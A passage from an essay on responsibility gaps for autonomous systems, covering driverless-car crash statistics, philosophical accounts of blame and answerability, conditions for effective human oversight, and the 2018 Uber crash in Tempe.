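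A rate is very useful for making sure that victims receive money. A company that expects ten serious crashes a year can insure against them without knowing where they will happen. If each cost 2 million dollars, the company could cover the total by adding 20 cents a mile to its fares. Nobody has to be at fault for this to work, and the Privy Council expressly left the rules of strict liability alone. Because Matthias rarely separates blame from liability, he misses that statistics are much more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who did wrong.

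### The crash records

Real crash rates for driverless cars can now replace the imaginary one. The newest in a peer-reviewed journal come from Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They compared the crash rates of Waymo's taxis over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel to human crash rates, which they calculated from police reports and state mileage data. The biggest improvement over the human rates was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

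Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The rates count each vehicle's involvement in a crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
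| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had about three. The fleet in the illustration, at 0.1 per million miles, would be roughly twice as safe as these human drivers and much more dangerous than Waymo.

These are the company's own figures, but researchers at an American institute funded by insurers also found a large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. For 2021 to 2024, the rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, according to the IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash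 less often than people*. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

An operator can foresee what kinds of crashes its cars will have, as well as how many. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from American operators of driverless cars into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. In Waymo's data, 88 of roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. A company with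 these records could hardly claim that it had not foreseen other drivers running into the back of its cars.

The comparisons have limits, several of which Waymo lists. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for injuries of any severity. The type of car also matters, but apparently not much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

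These rates also cover only one company. Jang notes that only a few operators publish their mileage, which is needed to calculate a rate. On the strictest definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 incidents in Jang's comparison period were Waymo's, partly because operators fill in the federal form differently.

The number of crashes can rise even when the rate per mile falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that crashes with injury or property damage involving autonomous vehicles on American roads fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the distance the vehicles drove increased about 3.3-fold. On those figures, the number of such crashes nearly doubled, so operators could foresee more harm than the year before even though each mile had become safer.

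### Outside the tested conditions

A crash rate describes the conditions in which it was measured. Over the 67 million miles that Waymo drove in Los Angeles, average human drivers would have had about ten crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo recorded none. By the calculation above, a driver no better than average would match that record only about once in 20,000 tries. Waymo also recorded none in the Atlanta area, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Average drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta record alone is therefore weak evidence, and anyone who relies on it is assuming that the cars drive there much as they do in Los Angeles.

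That assumption may be reasonable for two American cities, but it would be less so for a first winter in heavy snow. The record on ordinary streets also did not show how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes. New software raises the same problem, because part of a company's record comes from versions it no longer uses. Robots with living parts may raise it for each robot, because no two are quite alike.

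In war the assumption is often unsafe. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), asks what level of predictability is appropriate for an AI weapon "in any given instance of use". This is better than asking whether the weapon is predictable in general, since a system that reliably identifies tanks in a desert may do badly in a town. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor, scarce or biased data can make military systems behave unpredictably and lead to violations of international law. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that AI weapons use models developed for civilian purposes and may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

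Armies also can't build a track record the way a taxi company can. Waymo's cars drive through the same cities every day, and other road users are mostly trying not to hit them. An enemy has every reason to create conditions the weapon's makers did not test, and will change tactics once it learns what fools the weapon, so even a thousand successful strikes may be weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in the next campaign.

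An officer who uses a weapon outside its tested conditions may have no idea how often it will attack the wrong people. But the officer can foresee that it might, so by the standard of *Hughes* the kind of harm is foreseeable even when its rate is unknown. The officer has no basis, however, for judging that the risk is acceptable. Some people want to ban weapons that are unpredictable in this way. Short of a ban, an army can rely on limits that do not depend on the weapon recognising anything, such as giving it too little fuel to reach the nearest town.

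## Tracing responsibility to the choice to build and deploy

An army that gives a weapon too little fuel to reach the nearest town makes that choice before the weapon takes off. Once it is in the air, people may be unable to intervene. Philosophers first used a much more ordinary example to discuss whether an earlier choice can make people responsible for later harm.

### The drunk driver

A man drinks all evening, drives home and hits a cyclist. By then he may have been too drunk to see her or to brake in time, but hardly anyone would excuse him for lacking control, because he was sober when he drove to the bar, knew what alcohol does to drivers, and could have left the car at home. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it bases his responsibility for the crash on an earlier choice that led to it.

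Tracing does not work for every earlier choice. If somebody had secretly spiked the man's lemonade, he would not have chosen to get drunk. If a new medicine with no warning on the label had made him drowsy, he could not have foreseen the danger. And some choices lead to a crash without being wrong. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) compares the drunk driver to a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She also chose to drive, knowing that drivers sometimes kill people, but she is not to blame, however terrible the result.

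The earlier choice may also be someone else's. A person who sabotages a car can be to blame when its driver crashes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, the safety officers at a factory fail to put crucial safeguards in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, and responsibility traces back to the safety officers. A fully self-driving car has no operator, so if anyone is to blame for a crash, it is probably an enabler.

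### A careful firm and a freak death

A company that releases a learning system usually knows that it cannot predict everything the system will do. Before the release, this unpredictability is more like a warning than the excuse Matthias takes it to be. The company has full control over whether to release the system, and it can foresee the kinds of harm that may follow. If it skips tests to beat a competitor, it is in the same position as the drunk driver and cannot defend itself by saying that it did not expect the system's behavior.

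A careful company is in a different position. Suppose a firm has tested its driverless cars for years, in every condition its engineers and outside reviewers could think of, and the cars crash much less often than human drivers. One evening, two removal men carry a large mirror across a street in front of one of the cars. Its cameras record a reflection of empty road, and the mirror deflects its laser beams, so the car doesn't slow down. It kills one of the men. The engineers had tested the cars with shop windows and wet roads, but nobody inside or outside the firm had thought of a mirror being carried across the street.

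When the firm chose to release the car, it could foresee that one of its cars would eventually kill a pedestrian. But the release was reasonable, so tracing responsibility for the death leads back to a choice that nobody can fairly criticise. Philosophers still disagree widely about who is responsible.

### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks that many people owe an answer to someone harmed by an autonomous system. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they satisfy two clauses. The causation clause requires that they caused or contributed to the harm. The obligation clause requires that they already had a duty to guard against that type of harm. Neither clause requires fault, so someone who did everything their duty required but was unlucky can satisfy both.

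Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Williams used the case to discuss agent-regret, the sorrow people feel when they have caused something terrible, even innocently, while Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes the parents. They may ask him what happened and whether he was being careful, and it would be callous to reply that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, though it can be short, even if they already know that he did nothing wrong, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

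To explain why, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who doesn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took precautions so that he would not hit anyone. Now that he has hit someone, part of the next best thing is to answer to the family.

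Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, says that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. The driver does not think he had a good reason to hit the child, and he has no cause to change how he makes decisions. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker could say that the driver owes the parents only kindness. But a passer-by could offer kindness too, and the parents would probably not feel that a passer-by's account could replace the driver's, which counts in favour of Kiener's view.

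After the accident with the mirror, many of the firm's engineers, testers and managers would meet both clauses. Kiener therefore thinks the trouble with AI is that so many people are responsible. Making all of them answer is impractical, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone in a suitable position to volunteer. On Kiener's account, volunteers were already answerable, and by volunteering they give other people permission to hold them to it.

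One objection is that the widow may want someone to blame, and answerability does not give her that. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if a kind of responsibility is both missing and needed, and that a fair practice of answering would remove the need for blame unless the answers revealed a fault. This is persuasive if the firm was careful, since nobody then deserves blame anyway. But it also means that Kiener can find an abundance of responsibility where Matthias finds a gap, even if they agree on who is blameworthy.

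### Many hands

In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management. But the courts did not impose a penalty that seemed to match the disaster, because they could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical debate, takes this case from Philip Pettit. It also discusses what Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands, in which so many people may contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it.

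Part of the difficulty is that each person's share of responsibility may be small. In Kiener's example, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, buys fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on slick surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. A real crash might also involve imperfect sensors, a faint warning signal and a safety rule that didn't anticipate the situation, each the work of different people.

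The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution. If a hundred people contributed equally, each might seem to have a negligible 1% of the responsibility. Kiener objects that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two assassins each fire a bullet, and only the two wounds together are fatal, each assassin has partly caused the whole death, not caused half of it, and is answerable for all of it.

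It is also unclear how to measure a person's share. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less when both bullets are necessary than when either would have been enough. But if causing means making a difference, each contributes more when both are necessary, because the victim would have survived if either assassin had not fired. By this second measure, Carol and Dan each made all the difference. Kiener thinks proportion may affect the strength of a person's duty to answer and whom the victim should ask first, but not whether the person is answerable at all.

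This makes a great many people answerable. A junior tester who ran one simulation of wet roads may have contributed to the removal man's death, but it seems excessive to say she owes his widow an explanation. Kiener's view can make this less demanding, because contributors have to answer only when someone entitled to an answer asks for one, and a junior tester's duty may be weak. The widow is more likely to ask the head of the firm. But if that person joined last month, *Responsibility Gaps* questions whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something they had no part in.

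Sometimes a group makes a decision that none of its members supports because of the way it combines their judgements. Pettit's example is a committee voting on a pay cut, but the same thing can happen when a company decides whether to release a car. Suppose three reviewers vote separately on the sensors, the software and the test record, and the company releases the car if a majority approves each one. Each reviewer has doubts about a different item, so would vote against releasing the car. But every item gets two votes out of three, so the company releases the car. If it then kills someone, each reviewer can truthfully say that they thought it wasn't ready.

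Pettit concludes from cases like this that the company itself must be responsible, over and above its members. Tracing sometimes offers a simpler answer. Someone at the company adopted a rule that can release a car against the judgement of every reviewer. They could have discovered this with pencil and paper, and they are at fault if they didn't try.

### People who expected to gain

The removal man's widow might feel that the people who made money from the car should bear the burden of his death, regardless of who should have thought of mirrors. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a similar rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible. On this rule, responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that made the later situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally when they did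 so. Gong calls this earlier control "prerequisite control" and argues that every supposed responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

The executives who approved the car's release would meet these conditions because they had the power to keep it off the road, gave up that power voluntarily, and expected to profit. This reflects an attractive principle of fairness, that people who expose others to a risk for their own gain should not leave them with the losses.

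The rule works less well outside business. Imagine a charity whose unpaid volunteers release a robot that clears landmines, and the robot injures a farmer. If the volunteers expected no personal benefit, nobody meets the second condition, and the gap remains. Defenders of the rule could count the satisfaction of helping as a benefit, but then the condition would exclude hardly anyone. The condition is already rather broad, because a passenger who orders a driverless taxi also gives up control to get home.

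Expecting to gain is not a fault either. If a company and a charity each released the same car after taking the same care, it would be strange to blame only the company. Gong's rule is much more plausible for deciding who should pay or have to answer for harm than for deciding who deserves blame.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent (a machine or an organisation) did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So it must be possible to blame someone. If machines cannot bear blame, that someone must be a human being, which contradicts the condition that no human being can be blamed.

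Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. After something terrible happens, people may assume too quickly that somebody deserves blame, or they may overlook an enabler who does. They may also imagine a human in the machine's place, as Sparrow did when he said that a human pilot would be guilty of a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a better comparison is a young child, whom nobody would blame. They also have a good reply to the worry that companies will hide behind their machines, which is that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for what it does.

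However, the incoherence argument defeats only one definition of a gap. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. This definition is coherent, since a strong intuition can be wrong. So the argument shows that the widow should not describe what she feels is missing as blame that somebody deserves, but not that her feeling is confused.

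Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the concept of control gaps in place of responsibility gaps. A person has a control gap when they have less control over their behaviour than they should. For a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons, the standard is how well it should imitate someone who can. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he starts the engine, even if he gets home safely, and a badly tested self-driving car has one even if it has never hit anyone. The main advantage of the idea is that it gives the makers a duty to act before anyone is harmed. They can improve the machine's control, or reduce the control it needs by adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates.

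Whether the firm's car had a control gap depends on whether it exposed people to an unacceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the standard for machines may be higher than the standard for people, but they don't say how high. They also argue that if an accident is blameless, the risk must have been acceptable. This doesn't help the widow much, because she would need to know whether anyone was to blame before she could tell whether the risk was acceptable. The firm looks like the sober driver with the sun in her eyes, so they would probably call the death an accident. But the firm now knows about mirrors, so it won't have that defence if it leaves its cars as they are and the same thing happens again.

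Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, revises the idea again by dividing it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control is not distributed as it should be. The epistemic gap brings back a practical problem that the 2024 paper had set aside as less deep. Waymo's recall notice for freeway construction zones is a mild example, because it left the cause unclear. If a worker were injured in such a zone, better records would help them more than a new theory of blame.

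### Whether machines raise a new problem

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may sometimes occur but are little cause for concern. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes his position at length to attack it. Königs holds that a gap can arise only when harm does not result from carelessness or malice. If somebody was careless, they are to blame, however autonomous the machine was. This also answers the common worry that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. A careless manufacturer can still be blamed, so it still has a reason to take care.

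Champagne replies that nobody can accept that a gap exists and deny that it is a problem, just as nobody can say that a calamity did no harm. This part of the dispute is about how to define "gap", since Königs had anticipated the objection and says that if gaps are problems by definition, he denies that there are any.

Champagne also claims that a truly autonomous robot's decisions have no causal link to the people who built it, so it would make no difference whether they were saints or terrorists. This isn't true of today's driverless cars, because a firm's training data, sensors and speed limits affect how many people its cars hit. That is why it makes sense to blame a careless firm. A better objection to Königs is that fear of blame makes companies careful only if outsiders can find out when they have been careless, and most of the evidence is in the companies' own files.

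Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there are gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument. If responsibility leads back to a human, there is no gap. If it does not, and it would also be wrong to hold the machine responsible, then nobody should be held responsible, and it is a mistake to insist that someone must be. On this view, the widow's anger at the firm would be natural but misplaced.

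This is a good reply to anyone who insists that somebody must be to blame for the removal man's death. But it applies equally to every harm that nobody is to blame for, so it cannot show whether a society should accept many more of them. Sparrow worried that autonomous weapons would make such deaths normal.

Tigard himself gives a reason to care about this. His later article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, describes holding people responsible as a way to communicate moral demands and improve future behaviour. If the practice does that, people lose those benefits when there is rarely anyone to hold responsible, even though no guilty person has escaped. *Find the Gap* supports part of Tigard's view, since people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in their control and knowledge, but it criticises him for not explaining clearly what justifies these practices.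 It argues that they are justified because they help people become more responsible.

### Gaps worth having

Danaher thinks people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument applies only to tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unfulfilled. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who both need it faces such a choice. She may feel guilty for years whatever she does, and other people may blame her unfairly. If she handed the decision to a colleague, the colleague would suffer instead, but a machine would not. Danaher concludes that it can be right to delegate a tragic choice to a reliable machine and then not look for a person to hold responsible.

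Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegation does not remove responsibility. Hospital managers who would be responsible for dividing a budget between treatments are still responsible if they let a program divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be justified separately from its result. Two farmers who disagree about a field can sensibly take the dispute to an arbitrator without being responsible for the boundary the arbitrator draws. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whoever makes it.

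That last point weakens the case for using a machine, because if the managers do not deserve blame, people could stop blaming them. Danaher doubts that people will change so easily, and hopes that machines could break the habit. But somebody still has to decide what the program should aim for, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and that person may face the tragic choice in a more general form. Danaher accepts that programs can make such trade-offs more explicit, but answers that designers can also build systems that hide them.

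Hidden trade-offs would help a company that wanted to avoid criticism. Danaher gives the example of Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when people discovered that it had helped advertisers to target antisemites. He wants people to discuss openly whether a decision is really tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests public insurance funds to compensate people who are harmed unexpectedly. The discussion seems unlikely to be very open if nobody can find out how the system weighs one patient against another.

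The car that hit the removal man failed to detect him, so it faced no tragic choice, and Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in this case. The argument might give one if the car had detected both him and a cyclist and could have avoided only one of them.

### Where the verdicts differ

Applied to the removal man's death, the other positions give roughly these verdicts:

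| Position | Does anyone deserve blame? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No | There is a responsibility gap, and morality and law must deal with it |
| Kiener | No, unless an inquiry finds a fault | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent such deaths must answer if the widow asks |
| Gong | The rule assigns responsibility, which need not mean blame | The executives who gave up control and expected to profit bear most of the responsibility |
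| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | No, if the risk was acceptable | It was an accident, and the firm must keep its cars' risks acceptable |
| Königs | No | There may be a gap, but it is little cause for concern |
| Tigard | No | There is no gap, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit |

Most of them agree that nobody deserves blame. Whether to call the case a gap, an accident or an abundance of responsibility depends largely on what "responsible" means. If the widow's lawyer found an email in which a manager told a tester to drop his warning about mirrors, most of the disagreement would disappear, because nearly everyone would blame the manager.

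Some of the disagreements would still matter to her if no such email existed. If Kiener is right, engineers who did nothing wrong have to talk to her when she asks. If Gong is right, the executives bear a burden that the charity's volunteers might not. Königs and Matthias agree about the facts of the case but disagree about how much it matters, and that disagreement could affect whether a government allows such machines.

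Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace many of these disputes to an older one. Some philosophers think that facts about people's control and knowledge settle who is responsible, and that praise and blame should follow those facts. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are made responsible by the practices of holding one another responsible, which include resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held Strawson's view and also believed in responsibility gaps.

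On the second view, a society might make firms responsible for everything their cars did by coming to resent them for it. But blaming toddlers would not make them blameworthy, so defenders of the view usually add that the resentment must be fitting. They will find it hard to explain why resentment would fit a firm that had tested its car so carefully, unless they go back to what the firm controlled and what it could have known.

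## What a human supervisor can and cannot control

A firm that cannot predict everything its machine will do often assigns a person to watch it, from the driving seat or a remote screen. If that person can step in whenever the machine goes wrong, somebody has control, and there should be no responsibility gap. In practice, the person may see too little, have too little time to react, or stop paying attention because the machine rarely fails.

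### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, and that a supervisor can do this only under four conditions. The supervisor needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would prevent it. They need self-control, so that they can choose any available action and carry it out. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly.

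Suppose a worker is supervising a factory robot when its arm swings towards a colleague. To stop it, she needs a working stop button, and she has to notice the arm, be alert enough to press the button, and care more about her colleague than about the day's output. Sterz and colleagues still count it as self-control if she presses the button by reflex.

A supervisor lacks causal power when the button is broken, when the organisation routinely ignores what its supervisors report, or when the chance to intervene lasts only a fraction of a second. A soldier with a few seconds to approve a strike may have a working button and still be unable to find out whether the target is correct.

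A supervisor who can intervene in a system but can't tell what state it is in can do more harm than one who can do neither. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. If the operators had been unable to override the automatic safety system, the accident would probably have been minor.

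A supervisor can also have all the relevant facts and misjudge them because of the machine's output. A judge who sees that a program has rated a defendant as likely to reoffend tends to notice the facts that fit the rating. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing people the program's output only after they have made up their own minds.

Self-control is hard to maintain in a dull job. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight will fail even if the person is conscientious. Conflicting orders and incentives can also undermine a supervisor's intentions. A recruiter who must check a hiring program for unfairness may also have orders to interview only the candidates who look strongest on paper. A supervisor who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful decisions through to avoid justifying herself.

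Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective supervisor is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. An official who overrides a fair admissions program because he is racist is therefore fully responsible, though useless as a safeguard, which seems right. But the formula also implies that a supervisor who falls asleep is not responsible for what happens while she sleeps. That is too lenient if she stayed up all night before her shift. Like the drunk driver, she may lack self-control now because of an earlier choice, so the formula must be supplemented by tracing responsibility back to that choice.

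The conditions are also vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions program may need only a committee that is free to disregard its output. People seem to feel the difference between real and nominal oversight. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a meaningful choice, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

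### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

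The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
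| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
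| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But every time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not track her steady movement across the road. The software was also not designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

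Uber had designed the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would slow down gently and sound an alert, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The system gave no warning when the delay began, so the human supervisor, who alone could have stopped the car during that second, did not know that the system had recognised an emergency.

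Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle competing commands. These obstacles could be overcome, since after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's commands would have priority. Volvo also simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable.

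### What the operator and the company did

The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, but that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, on her knee.

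The NTSB found that the driver had a clear view of Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was still finishing a curve at first, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who saw her then and braked fully within 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would at a steady speed, so the driver may have had somewhat longer.

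Vasquez therefore had causal power and could have had epistemic access if she had looked. But she was not paying attention, and Uber had done a lot to make inattention likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had also completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

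Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained half of them and dismissed the others. The company kept no record of how often it checked, so nobody knows how many more it would have caught with regular checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance. Uber's test division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety management.

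### One conviction

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its failure to deal with their loss of attention, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability.

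The criminal outcomes were much more one-sided. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the case back for a decision about the operator and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driving seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family by then (Meyer, 2019).

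Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

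### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back. Many news reports nevertheless focused on the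 pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

Elish does not think every failure of automation produces a moral crumple zone. The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiation machine mostly escaped public blame. They could tell the machine had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

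Elish applies the idea to Tempe, writing before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of sitting idle and then taking over instantly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, raises the same doubt and classifies the car as Level 3. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4. A finished car at either level would not need somebody to watch the road all the time, but the test car did.

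Vasquez, the operator, fits Elish's description only in part. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to save the plane while working from misleading information. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen, but according to investigators she was streaming a show, which she knew was against the rules. She deserves some blame for that, even though the job was badly designed. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but while complacency can explain why an operator's mind wanders, it does much less to excuse streaming a show.

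The other half of Elish's idea fits better. The operator's fault does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Suppose she had left her phone at home but was daydreaming on the 74th loop when Herzberg stepped into the road. She would deserve far less blame, but Uber would deserve just as much, since it hardly ever checked which kind of operator it had in its cars. Yet only the operator faced criminal charges. Civil courts can divide fault between driver and manufacturer, as a Florida jury did in 2025 after a fatal crash involving a distracted Tesla driver. Some newer laws also protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution while the car drives itself.

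### Attention and takeover time

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. The NTSB reviewed studies of it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. They also get worse at this as the automation gets better. An operator stays alert if the car makes a mistake every ten minutes, but learns to expect no mistakes if they happen only every few months.

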